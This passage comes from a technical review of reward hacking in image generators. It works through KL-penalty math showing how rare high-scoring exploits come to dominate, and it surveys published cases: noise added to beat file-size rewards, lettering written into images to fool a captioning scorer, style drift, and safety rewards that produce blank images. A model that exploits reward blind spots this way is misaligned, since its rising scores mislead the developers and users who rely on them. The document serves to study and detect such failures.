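Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy equals the true value plus independent noise, both following bell curves. Selecting high scores then partly selects lucky noise, and each extra proxy point brings only a fraction of a point of true value:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

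If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. The gains are smaller than expected, but they never become losses. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy learns to score longer answers higher, and keeps doing so long after extra length stops helping.

A KL penalty makes it possible to calculate how such outputs take over. Let $r(x)$ be the proxy score of image $x$, $p_0(x)$ its probability under the original model and $b$ the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the distribution $p$ that maximises

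$$\sum_x p(x)\,r(x) - b\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

The solution weights each image by its original probability times an exponential of its score:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/b}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Writing $r(x)$ as $b\log e^{r(x)/b}$ and moving it inside the other logarithm turns the objective into

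$$-b\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*) + b\log Z$$

The second term doesn't depend on $p$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at $p = p^*$. As *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes, the formula has the form of the Boltzmann distribution in physics, with $b$ in the role of temperature.

He and colleagues draw attention to what this implies for any two images:

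$$\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)} = \frac{p_0(x_1)}{p_0(x_2)}\; e^{(r(x_1)-r(x_2))/b}$$

The original odds stay fixed, while the exponential factor grows without limit as $b$ shrinks. An example with three kinds of image shows the effect. Ordinary images have probability 0.9, a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 0. Good images have probability 0.0999, a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 1. Exploits have probability 0.0001, a proxy score of 2 and a true value of −1.

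| Penalty $b$ | Ordinary | Good | Exploits | Mean proxy | Mean true value | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.0% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 76.8% | 23.2% | 0.06% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 13.5% | 82.0% | 4.5% | 0.91 | 0.78 | 1.7 |
| 0.15 | 0.6% | 55.6% | 43.7% | 1.43 | 0.12 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.002% | 4.3% | 95.7% | 1.96 | −0.91 | 8.7 |

For $b = 0.25$, the weights before dividing by $Z$ are 0.9 for ordinary images, $0.0999 \times e^4 \approx 5.45$ for good ones and $0.0001 \times e^8 \approx 0.30$ for exploits. Dividing each by their sum, 6.65, gives the percentages in the table. Good images start out 999 times as common as exploits, but the weighting multiplies the ratio of exploits to good images by $e^{1/b}$. This factor is 2.7 at $b = 1$ and 55 at $b = 0.25$. At $b = 0.1$ it is about 22,000, which leaves 22 exploits for every good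 image.

The proxy rises throughout, but true value peaks near $b = 0.24$ and drops below its starting level just under $b = 0.15$, where the generator crosses Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold for hacking.

An exploit too rare to notice in the original model can therefore dominate after fine-tuning. Someone who looked through 1,000 of the original model's images would have less than a 10% chance of seeing even one exploit. As $b$ approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring images, however rare they were. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion with a bound on the damage from optimising a proxy. The bound includes the largest overestimate for any option, so one large error can be enough to cause damage.

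Close agreement with human judgement on ordinary images is also weak protection. In the example, the correlation between proxy and true value is about 0.995 before training, and the proxy misranks only about one random pair of images in 5,000. It would look nearly perfect in any test on the original model's output. Real preference models are far less accurate, and their test sets are no better at revealing errors on images that don't exist yet.

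The calculation describes the best possible outcome for the objective, which training may never reach. Reinforcement learning learns only from images the generator makes, so a run could miss an isolated exploit. Real exploits are probably less isolated, since training can move from a slightly odd picture with a slightly higher score to an odder one. A method such as DRaFT, which follows the reward's gradient, doesn't need to generate an exploit before moving towards it.

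Training length and reward normalisation can add pressure too. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, so training for longer does roughly what lowering $b$ does. Normalising rewards within a group can add pressure because, when the rewards are close together, it makes their differences larger relative to the penalty.

### Changes that resemble hacking

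A generator can also get worse, or simply change, for other reasons. Tracking the training reward, the quality of individual images and the variety across images helps to distinguish these cases.

| | Training reward | Single pictures, by the true goal | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Rises | Worse | Often falls |
| Style drift nobody asked for | Usually rises | About as good as before | May fall |
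| Loss of diversity | Rises | As good or better | Falls |
| Training instability | Falls or jumps about | Worse | Unpredictable |

*DiffExp* (2025) describes a case of style drift. A generator was trained with ImageReward to follow a prompt that included a bicycle, but none of the pictures it made during training contained one. The generator changed the style of its pictures instead, and they matched the prompt no better than before. Such a shift counts as hacking if people like the new style less. The boundary is often unclear. According to *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025), training on PickScore tends to add texture, which may please people up to a point and then becomes excessive.

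An image generator can lose diversity while each picture remains good. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, different starting noise began to produce very similar pictures. Yet the two image-quality scores were 6.15 and 4.16, close to the 5.92 and 4.22 of a run that had the penalty and kept its variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to maximising average reward itself. The exponential formula is consistent with this, since even with a perfect $r$, a small $b$ puts nearly all the probability on the few top-scoring images.

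Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, explain why an ordinary reward can't prevent a loss of diversity. An average reward combines the scores of individual pictures, while diversity is a property of the whole set. If diversity is part of what people want, a reward for single pictures omits it, and it is reasonable to call its loss reward hacking, as He and colleagues do.

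Training instability is a fault in the optimiser. For example, Qwen-Image-2.0 produced incoherent pictures when its developers used guidance in the weight updates. Instability can also arise because each denoising step samples from a Gaussian whose standard deviation, $\sigma_t$, is close to zero in the last steps. The log-probability of a step contains a squared distance divided by $2\sigma_t^2$, so a tiny deviation in those steps produces a very large number. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* drops the divisor for this reason.

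One way to identify such a fault is to change the optimiser and keep the reward. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) replaces importance-weight clipping with a limit based on the exact KL divergence. Training then stays stable over repeated passes through the same images, whereas with clipping it deteriorates. Degraded output alone doesn't show whether the cause is an optimiser fault or reward hacking. In a second *CoRe* run, without the extra training loss that had held the generator near real videos, the output blurred from about step 15 and collapsed by step 100. The reward rose rapidly as the videos blurred, which points to hacking, even though the result looked like a crashed run.

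### Measures kept out of training

The training reward can't reveal hacking, because it rises whether or not the pictures improve. In the worked example, it is highest at $b = 0.1$, where true value is lowest. Testing on new prompts shows whether the generator has merely memorised its training prompts, but it can miss hacking, because an exploit that works on one prompt may work on others, where the flawed reward will also score it highly. Detecting hacking requires a different measure that the generator wasn't trained to raise.

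That measure must also make different mistakes from the training reward. Suppose a second scorer, never used in training, gives both exploits and good images a 1. Its average score rises from 0.10 before training to 0.86 at $b = 0.25$ and 1.00 at $b = 0.1$. Anyone who relied on it would conclude that the generator had become flawless, when nearly all its outputs were exploits.

Blind spots of this kind are common among image scorers. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one sound image and one that had structural faults such as distorted objects. They then checked how often each scorer preferred the sound one, counting ties as half:

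| Scorer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 |
| HPS | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 0.51 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | 0.39 |

Guessing would give 0.50, and with only 202 pairs, a result of 0.53 is indistinguishable from chance. The two rewards with the lowest results seem to rate the faulty pictures higher. Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the pairs, presumably because a distorted object is still recognisable. In one of Hong and colleagues' runs, a generator trained on HPS also gained on the aesthetic predictor. A developer who used that predictor as the independent check would have seen both scores rise and no sign of the structural faults.

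Scorers often share errors because they have common origins. The LAION predictor, PickScore and the first two versions of HPS are all built on CLIP. Using a different network helps somewhat. Yang and colleagues trained their reward model on the same mixture of preference data as HPS v3 but built it on an image generator, and the two rewards led to different faults. Visible hacking still appeared at a similar stage in both runs. The cross-reward test of Zhang and colleagues, which scores a generator with reward models it was not trained on, therefore depends on how independent those models are of the training reward. A drop in the second score is a useful warning of hacking, but a steady score is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

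Human judgement is the most obvious independent measure. *Z-Reward* (2026) found that its image model's automatic scores had risen on 400 held-out prompts, then ran a blind human comparison on the same prompts. The trained model won by a net 41.3% over the earlier version. This is good evidence that the model had really improved by that point in training, but a single comparison can't show whether quality had already peaked.

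A held-out measure also loses some of its independence with use. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the best held-out score, or keeps adjusting settings until that score improves, is optimising for it too, though much less intensively than training would. When the measure is human ratings, people can also reward what only looks right. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so.

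## How models have gamed their rewards

Some of the clearest cases of reward hacking in image generators come from the DDPO experiments of 2023. Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on several rewards without a KL penalty, and left over-optimisation for others to study. For their examples, they hand-picked the last version of each model before its pictures began to deteriorate. They report on the paper's project page that with further training, the pictures eventually lost all recognisable content under every reward.

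### Rewards for file size

Black and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator with two rewards based on file size, using the names of 398 animals as prompts. When they rewarded small files, the generator removed the backgrounds and smoothed whatever remained. When they rewarded large files, it added sharp edges and fine noise until only noise was left.

The scores were correct in both cases. Noise is about the hardest thing to compress, because no pixel gives any information about its neighbours, and a blank picture is about the easiest. But the reward didn't require the picture to still show the animal in the prompt. This didn't matter early in training, because the original model already drew recognisable animals.

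Clark and colleagues got the same result with a different training method and a different formula. They passed each picture $x_0$ through a smooth approximation of JPEG at a fixed compression ratio of 4 to 1. They then compared the restored picture $\tilde{x}_0$ with the original:

$$r(x_0) = -\lVert x_0 - \tilde{x}_0 \rVert^2$$

Compression barely changes a plain picture, which scores close to zero, while a detailed one loses more and scores lower. Training on this reward produced uniform backgrounds and soft shapes. Reversing the sign produced intricate pictures and eventually strong texture with little meaning. One over-optimised picture shows an octopus with more than eight arms, perhaps because extra arms add edges. Two algorithms and two formulas led to the same failure, so the cause is probably the requirement that both rewards left out.

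Clark and colleagues also rewarded pictures for differing from copies of themselves rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The generator learned to make stylised black-and-white images rather than the lopsided compositions one might expect. The reward was the squared difference between pixels, which is largest when a black pixel is compared with a white one. High contrast therefore raises the score considerably, and nothing in the formula keeps the colours natural.

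### From photographs to artwork

Black and colleagues trained an image generator to score well on the LAION aesthetic predictor, using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The original model produced naturalistic pictures, but the trained model produced artistic drawings. The highest ratings in the predictor's training data went mostly to artwork, so a picture that looks like artwork tends to score well whatever it shows. The predictor doesn't receive the prompt, and nothing else in the reward depended on whether the user wanted a photograph.

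Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the user. A prompt such as "wolf" doesn't specify a medium, and many people would be happy with an attractive drawing. Someone who needed a photograph would be worse off, and asking for one in the prompt could not have changed the reward. By the earlier distinctions, the change began as style drift and had become hacking by the time further training destroyed the content of the pictures.

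The prompt-alignment reward based on LLaVA's descriptions was meant to measure only content, but it also changed the style. As training went on, nearly all the pictures became more like cartoons or artwork. Black and colleagues suggest two explanations. Animals that ride bikes or wash dishes probably appear more often in cartoons than in photographs in the original training data, so drawing a cartoon may be the easiest way to follow the prompt. Alternatively, LLaVA may recognise the content of simple cartoons more easily.

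Under the first explanation, the generator used its existing knowledge to do what the prompt asked. Under the second, the style raised the score by making the pictures easier for LLaVA to describe, so some of the apparent gain in alignment would only reflect easier description. Black and colleagues did not run an experiment to test which is right. In either case, the reward was based only on how closely the wording of LLaVA's description matched the wording of the prompt, so a change of style was not penalized unless LLaVA mentioned it.

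### Writing the number instead of drawing it

A more blatant exploit appeared with prompts of the form "*n* animals". The generator learned to write something like the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. In one example, the words "sixx ttutttas" appear above eight turtles.

The reward encouraged this lettering. If the prompt was "six turtles", as the lettering suggests, almost any picture of turtles would earn the credit for "turtles", but credit for "six" depended on whether LLaVA's description gave that number. LLaVA takes its visual features from CLIP, and researchers already knew that written words in a picture could mislead CLIP (a "typographic attack"). Rough lettering was presumably also easier for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to learn than counting.

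Unlike in the file-size cases, the scorer made a mistake here. The reward treated any number in the description as a count of objects, without checking that it was one. An object detector that counts bounding boxes would probably have given the eight turtles a low score, because it does not read the word "six". That would close this loophole but open others, because a detector may also count badly drawn turtles if it can still recognise them.

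A reward based on a detector can also lead a generator to overshoot. Clark and colleagues used the prompt "a bowl of fruit" and rewarded the generator for strawberries. They tried summing the detector's confidence scores for all the strawberries it found, and also tried using the areas of the boxes. The bowls contained more and more strawberries as training continued. This was the aim of the experiment, but a sum of this kind sets no limit on the number of strawberries.

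Clark and colleagues set out to fool an image classifier. They gave the generator a prompt such as "mouse" but rewarded it when the classifier labelled the result "cat". The generator mostly kept the shape of the mouse and gave it cat-like texture, which was enough to change the label because the classifier relied heavily on texture. Using such a classifier as an ordinary reward for drawing cats carries a similar risk, since the generator could earn much of the score by drawing fur without the right anatomy.

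### Four wolves in the park

The examples so far are individual pictures, but Black and colleagues also made one numerical check. They fine-tuned a single Stable Diffusion 1.5 model with ImageReward as the reward and tracked the LAION aesthetic score, which was not used in training. They trained the model on four prompts: "a green colored rabbit", "four wolves in the park", "a dog and a cat", and "a dog on the moon".

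On the wolves prompt, the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 reward queries (one query is one image scored). Black and colleagues call this over-optimisation significant, but not severe or unreasonably fast. The example pictures at 20,000 queries were still high quality.

This is weak evidence of hacking. The drop affected one prompt out of four, and each point on the curve averages only 50 images. A model that became better at counting could also lose points, because the aesthetic predictor may score a close portrait of one wolf higher than a picture of four complete wolves spread across a park. If the drop does reflect hacking, it is probably because ImageReward's single score lets a closer match with the prompt make up for a less attractive picture. A human comparison of early and late pictures would have shown whether people minded that trade-off.

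### Sameness and recognisable styles

When Clark and colleagues used DRaFT to fine-tune an image generator on the aesthetic predictor's scores, the pictures first improved and then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring image. They call this reward hacking and attribute it to a deficiency in the reward. The predictor, like any reward that scores pictures one at a time, does not measure variety.

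They tried two ways to restore the variety, and neither worked well. One was dropout, which switches off a random part of the reward network each time it scores an image. This was meant to stop the generator from relying on any one quirk of the network. The pictures still lost their variety, even with a dropout rate as high as 0.95. A plausible reason is that the reward network gave high scores to much the same style whichever parts were switched off.

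The other attempt added variety to the reward directly. A batch of $B$ images contains $B(B-1)/2$ pairs, and comparing them all would take too much compute, so Clark and colleagues compared the batch with itself in reverse order, which gives only $B/2$ pairs. They measured the difference within each pair either pixel by pixel or with LPIPS, a network-based measure of how different two images look. With a large weight on LPIPS, the images varied more, but their aesthetic scores fell and some became overly stylised. The added term rewarded images for differing in any way, including through an exaggerated style.

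Each reward also changed the images in a recognisable way. Clark and colleagues trained on the aesthetic predictor, PickScore and HPSv2 with the same animal prompts, and the results looked quite different even when generation started from the same noise. HPSv2 made the pictures more colourful and less like photographs. Unselected samples from longer runs on HPSv2 and on PickScore had lost variety and photorealism. If these rewards all measured the same human preference accurately, the results should have been much more alike.

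The scores suggest how much of the gain was specific to one reward:

| Model | Average HPS v2 score |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, untrained | 0.2695 |
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, the best model in the comparison without reward training | 0.2786 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, trained on PickScore | 0.2870 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, trained on HPS v2 | 0.3536 |

Training on HPS raised the HPS score by 0.084, roughly nine times the gap between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the best model without reward training. A few hours of fine-tuning is unlikely to have improved an old generator that much. Training on PickScore raised the HPS score by only 0.018, about a fifth as much. Even that gain may not reflect real improvement, since both scorers are built on CLIP.

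When Clark and colleagues combined all three rewards on a much larger set of prompts, the results were better but still flawed. The trained model drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly almost every time, whereas the original did so less than half the time. But it also added elaborate detail when the prompt specified a simple drawing. Human raters had probably preferred detail on most prompts, and the combined reward evidently still scored it too highly on prompts for simple drawings.

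A reward based only on the CLIP score, which leaves out image quality, failed in the opposite way. The score rose as intended, but image quality declined after many steps.

### One generator under four rewards

These early examples involve old generators, and the evidence comes mostly from looking at pictures. Hong and colleagues made a more systematic comparison on a newer model, Janus-Pro-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Unlike a diffusion model, it produces a picture as a sequence of numbered visual codes, much as a language model produces a sentence word by word, and a decoder turns the codes into pixels.

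Hong and colleagues trained separate copies of the model with four reward settings:

- HPS, as an example of a human preference reward.
- Grounding DINO, the object detector.
- A vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt, called ORM (outcome reward model).
- HPS and the detector together.

Each run passed through the training prompts three times, which took about 3,000 steps. Hong and colleagues tracked eight scorers during the runs, including the ones used for training. They plotted only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS run because its scores collapsed shortly afterwards.

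Each reward mainly raised the scores closest to it. Training on HPS raised the HPS and LAION aesthetic scores but lowered the detector and alignment scores. Training on the detector or the alignment judge steadily raised the training reward but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, a measure of image quality. No reward consistently improved the scores from three broader scorers, including PickScore. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier and more moderate gains.

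The pictures changed in ways that reflect what the rewards leave out. Fine-tuning with HPS produced colours so vivid, lighting so dramatic and backgrounds so rich that the pictures looked unrealistic. It also made object placement less accurate. HPS gives a single score for both appeal and match with the prompt, so a striking background can outweigh a misplaced object.

Rewards from the detector and the alignment judge led to simple scenes that were flatter and less varied than before, with the main objects in the centre. A detector reward depends on the requested objects and their positions, so anything else in the scene can only distract from them. Hong and colleagues attribute the alignment judge's similar effect to its training on prompts about objects, where a clear view of the main object earned a high score.

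Adding the detector to HPS did not remove the garish colours. HPS kept rising in that run and the detector did not penalise saturated pictures, so nothing in the summed reward discouraged them. Combining rewards helps only when one penalises a fault that another encourages.

Under all four settings, the pictures also contained structural faults, which Hong and colleagues call artifacts. For "a photo of a cup above a tennis racket", the rackets were bent into impossible shapes. Other pictures had duplicated limbs or overlapping outlines, and one showed a human body merged with a bear's head. The larger Janus-Pro-7B showed similar trends, and none of the rewards effectively reduced its artifacts.

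### What the scorers miss

The 202 pairs of sound and flawed pictures described earlier help to explain why the faults persisted. Accuracy alone combines two different weaknesses, so the counts are more informative:

| Scorer | Sound picture scored higher | Tie | Flawed picture scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
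| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| Alignment judge (ORM) | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |

When the detector gave the two pictures different scores, the less distorted one scored higher 46 times out of 59. Ties were much more common, however. In one pair for "a photo of a bird above a scissors", both pictures scored the maximum of 1.0. If two attempts at a prompt differ only in how distorted the objects are, and both score 1.0, training does not favour either.

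HPS has the opposite problem, since it never tied but was right only about half the time. In all four example pairs that Hong and colleagues print, it gave the flawed picture the higher score. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", the flawed picture scored 0.2896 and the sound one 0.2272. In another pair the scores were 0.2893 and 0.2878, a gap of only 0.0015, but normalisation can magnify differences this small. *Pref-GRPO*, an earlier method, identified this exaggeration as a cause of reward hacking, according to *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026).

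If the aesthetic predictor had picked at random, a split as uneven as 84 to 118 would occur only about 2% of the time. Some rewards encourage vivid colours without correcting distorted shapes, so the flawed pictures may have been more colourful on average, and the predictor may have favoured them for their colour rather than their flaws.

Hong and colleagues conclude that generators exploit this blind spot, raising their scores without producing correct structure. The counts are stronger evidence for the blind spot than for the exploitation. The detector tied in 143 of 202 pairs, so it mostly failed to penalize distortion rather than rewarding it, and HPS was close to neutral over the whole set. Hong and colleagues also report that the ArtifactReward score didn't rise meaningfully under any of the rewards, which would be consistent with faults that the original model already produced and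 training failed to correct.

### Worse than which model?

One way to check whether training damaged the pictures is to compare the trained models with the original. Hong and colleagues did this on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require some knowledge of the world. One of its prompts asks for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, and the picture should show mooncakes. GPT-4o grades each picture for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. The realism scores were as follows, with the 7B figures from the supplement by Hong and colleagues:

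| Training reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| Alignment judge | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS + detector | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.495 | 0.558 | 0.593 | 0.645 |

T2I-R1 is an existing method that combines four rewards: HPS, the detector, the alignment judge and a model that answers questions about the picture.

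Every trained version of the 1B model improved on the original in realism, consistency and aesthetic quality. WISE therefore offers no evidence of hacking in these runs by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which requires the true reward to end up below where it started. "Hacking" here has the weaker meaning that each reward rose while some other scores fell, and the pictures kept faults that a better reward would have removed.

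The other scores don't fully match GPT-4o's grades either. The LAION aesthetic score declined in the detector run, but GPT-4o's aesthetic grade rose from 0.379 to 0.440. The prompts were different, so both results may be correct. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as a rise in reward scores when people judge the images to be worse or find undesirable patterns in them. That test would help here. Hong and colleagues used human judgement to label the 202 pairs, but the benchmarks for the trained models all rely on other models as judges.

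The 7B results are stronger evidence of hacking. Training on HPS raised the aesthetic grade from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency from 0.434 to 0.416. The score on EvalAlign, which grades how faithful a picture is to reality and meaning, fell from 0.869 to 0.854. Another benchmark's combined score for perceived quality and match with the prompt fell from 0.981 to 0.956. Three sets of model judges therefore rated the HPS version below the original model. If these judges are a reasonable stand-in for the true goal, this is the decline that Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of hacking requires.

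The detector's effect on the 7B model was more mixed. Realism fell, but the overall WISE score stayed almost the same (0.4685 before and 0.4689 after), and the model gained on both of the other benchmarks. The EvalAlign results deserve less weight than the rest because the 7B scores for the detector alone and for HPS plus the detector are identical to four decimal places, both with and without ArtifactReward, which may be a copying error.

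The size of the original model probably explains much of the difference. The 1B model started from a realism score of only 0.355, so a crude reward could still make its pictures clearer and more coherent. The 7B model had less to gain from these improvements, so garish colour or empty backgrounds were more likely to outweigh them. If so, a reward that looks safe on a small model can damage a better one. Two model sizes aren't enough to establish this as a rule, and the alignment judge raised realism at both sizes.

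The comparison with the original model also can't show whether realism had peaked at an earlier step. The HPS run on the 1B model collapsed soon after step 1,200, so its improvement over the original was temporary.

### A reward for the missing requirement

ArtifactReward, the question about unrealistic flaws described earlier, is Hong and colleagues' attempt to add the omitted requirement. The original question was a single line asking about artifacts that don't look realistic. In each round of rewriting, the automatic procedure took a sample of the labelled pictures that the current wording misjudged, generated a critique of the wording and produced revised versions. It kept the versions with the highest log-likelihood on the labels:

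$$y\log p_{\text{yes}} + (1-y)\log(1-p_{\text{yes}})$$

where $y$ is 1 for a flawed picture and 0 for a sound one, and $p_{\text{yes}}$ is the model's probability of "yes". A flawed picture contributes −0.11 if $p_{\text{yes}}$ is 0.9 and −2.30 if it is 0.1, so confident mistakes cost the most. An example of the final wording directs the model to irregular lighting, the placement of objects and blending errors, and tells it to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

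The accuracy of 0.80 on the 202 pairs may be somewhat too high. Hong and colleagues tuned the question on about 200 pictures and don't say, in the paper or its supplement, whether any of those pictures were also in the test pairs. They describe no separate test set. A short written question can't memorise individual pictures as a trained network can, which should limit any inflation from overlap. Even without overlap, ArtifactReward had an advantage over the other scorers, because it alone was tuned on the distinction that the test measures.

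The training results are better evidence that ArtifactReward works. Adding it raised WISE realism in all ten comparisons, and with it the HPS and detector versions of the 7B model scored well above the original. GPT-4o graded the images, while ArtifactReward uses Qwen2.5-VL, so the gain isn't just the result of using the same model for reward and grading. But both models were given similar questions about realism, and they may miss the same flaws.

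Adding ArtifactReward to HPS lowered the 1B model's aesthetic grade from 0.612 to 0.547 and the 7B model's from 0.653 to 0.582. Hong and colleagues attribute this to less exaggerated colour, which fits the pictures. A user who wants a realistic photograph would probably accept the lower grade, but one who wants a vivid poster might not. The effect also depends on the other reward. GPT-4o graded the detector versions slightly higher once ArtifactReward was added, with a clear gain for the 1B version, from 0.440 to 0.507.

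ArtifactReward also leaves out some requirements. It receives the picture without the prompt, so a flawless picture of the wrong thing should score well, and a plain scene has fewer places for faults to appear. On the 7B model, adding ArtifactReward to HPS more than restored the realism that HPS had damaged, but consistency with the prompt recovered only partly, to 0.426, compared with 0.434 for the original model.

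## When a safety reward damages fidelity

Like ArtifactReward, most safety rewards score a picture only by what is absent from it. They give a high score when a detector finds no nudity, violence or other content on its list, so a blank picture scores high.

Safety training has to reduce prompt alignment when a prompt calls for an explicit picture, because no picture can both follow that prompt and be safe. That loss is the purpose of the training. But training can also blur or distort the safe pictures, or make the generator worse at harmless prompts such as "three dogs". This damage is avoidable in principle, so it is a better test of a safety reward than the loss of alignment on explicit prompts.

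### Putting a weight on safety

Suppose a generator can respond to an unsafe prompt in three ways, each scored from 0 to 1 for safety $S$ and fidelity $F$. A literal picture has $S = 0$ and $F = 1$, and a blank picture has $S = 1$ and $F = 0$. A safe redrawing, which shows the same people in clothes that look slightly unnatural, has $S = 0.9$ and $F = 0.7$.

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The Pareto frontier is the set of options that nothing dominates. All three pictures are on it, so choosing between them means deciding how much each goal matters. The usual way is a weighted sum, with weight $w$ on safety:

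$$R = wS + (1-w)F$$

| Weight $w$ | Literal | Blank | Redrawing | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.72 | Literal |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | Redrawing |
| 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.875 | Tie |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.89 | Blank |

The redrawing's total reward is $0.7 + 0.2w$. This is higher than the literal picture's $1-w$ when $w$ is above 0.25, and higher than the blank picture's $w$ when $w$ is below 0.875. A designer who cautiously sets $w$ to 0.95 therefore trains the generator to produce blank pictures. The same happens if the reward has no fidelity term, which is equivalent to $w = 1$.

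The workable range of $w$ also depends on the generator, so a weight that suits one model may damage another. If a generator's best redrawing has a fidelity of only 0.3, that redrawing scores highest only when $w$ is between about 0.44 and 0.75.

A weighted sum can also miss options that someone might reasonably want. A lightly blurred picture with a safety of 0.5 and a fidelity of 0.75 is also on the frontier, but no weight gives it the highest score, because it scores above the redrawing only when $w$ is below 0.11 and above the literal picture only when $w$ is above 0.33. A constraint, such as "the highest fidelity with a safety of at least 0.4", would select it. Lamba and colleagues classify training methods partly by whether they treat safety as an explicit constraint or as one preference among others. Constraints also need to be chosen carefully, since a minimum safety of 0.95 would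 leave only the blank picture.

Harmless prompts should be easier, because a picture can be both safe and good. The risk is that normalisation magnifies small differences in the detector's output. Among four acceptable beach pictures with unsafe scores of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, the last would get a strongly negative advantage. Over many prompts, this would push the generator away from anything that even faintly resembles unsafe content.

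### Rewards that only penalise

Clark and colleagues ran an early safety experiment with DRaFT in 2023, using a classifier for unsafe images as the reward. They chose the prompt "swimsuit", which can be drawn as a person wearing one or as the garment alone. The original model mostly drew people, but after fine-tuning it drew swimsuits laid flat.

The example comes without measurements, but it is useful because the prompt was harmless and pictures with and without people both match it. The classifier presumably scored bare skin as slightly riskier than fabric, and nothing in the reward favoured showing people. The change would suit a shop that wanted plain product photographs, but someone who wanted a family at the beach would get pictures without people and no message explaining why.

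In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) used a much more extreme pure penalty. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on about 1,500 prompts for nude images and used the CLIP score multiplied by −1 as the reward, so a picture received a higher reward the less it resembled its prompt. Nudity almost disappeared, but the pictures also lost their colour and structure and no longer matched any prompt, safe or unsafe.

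Kumar and colleagues compared this reward with several alternatives on the same test. In the table, the unsafe score is NudeNet's average score on prompts that ask for nudity, and CLIP-T is the CLIP score between the picture and its prompt. The harmless prompts are those used in training alongside the unsafe ones.

| Reward | Harmless prompts | CLIP-T (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | Unsafe score |
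|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 27.07 | 90.91 | 0.99 |
| Penalty only | None | 23.31 | 167.49 | 0.018 |
| Safe-CLIP | 2,000 | 28.41 | 91.84 | 0.700 |
| Safe-CLIP | 7,000 | 28.76 | 99.59 | 0.246 |
| Safe-CLIP | 100,000 | 28.23 | 93.27 | 0.816 |
| Safe-CLIP with a LLaVA penalty | 7,000 | 28.44 | 103.40 | 0.151 |
| Steering reward | 7,000 | 28.74 | 98.52 | 0.002 |

The Safe-CLIP rewards favour pictures that match harmless prompts and penalise those that match unsafe ones. The LLaVA version also subtracts a fixed amount, such as 5 points, when LLaVA judges that a picture fits an unsafe description. Kumar and colleagues found that this sometimes distorted pictures that were only borderline unsafe.

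Kumar and colleagues' own method, the steering reward, beats the penalty-only reward on all three measures. Another reward achieved an unsafe score nine times lower than the one that ruined the pictures, with far less damage. Only the original model, Safe-CLIP with 2,000 harmless prompts and the steering reward are on the Pareto frontier for FID and the unsafe score.

This comparison of reward formulas is confounded, however, because the penalty-only run was also the only one trained without harmless prompts, so nothing in its training reinforced the generator's ability to draw ordinary things. The formula explains why empty pictures scored well, but the damage may have spread so far because those prompts were missing.

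### A reward that moves the target

The steering reward replaces the penalty with a safer target. It uses the text and image encoders of HPS v2, which turn each text and each image into a vector of length 1.

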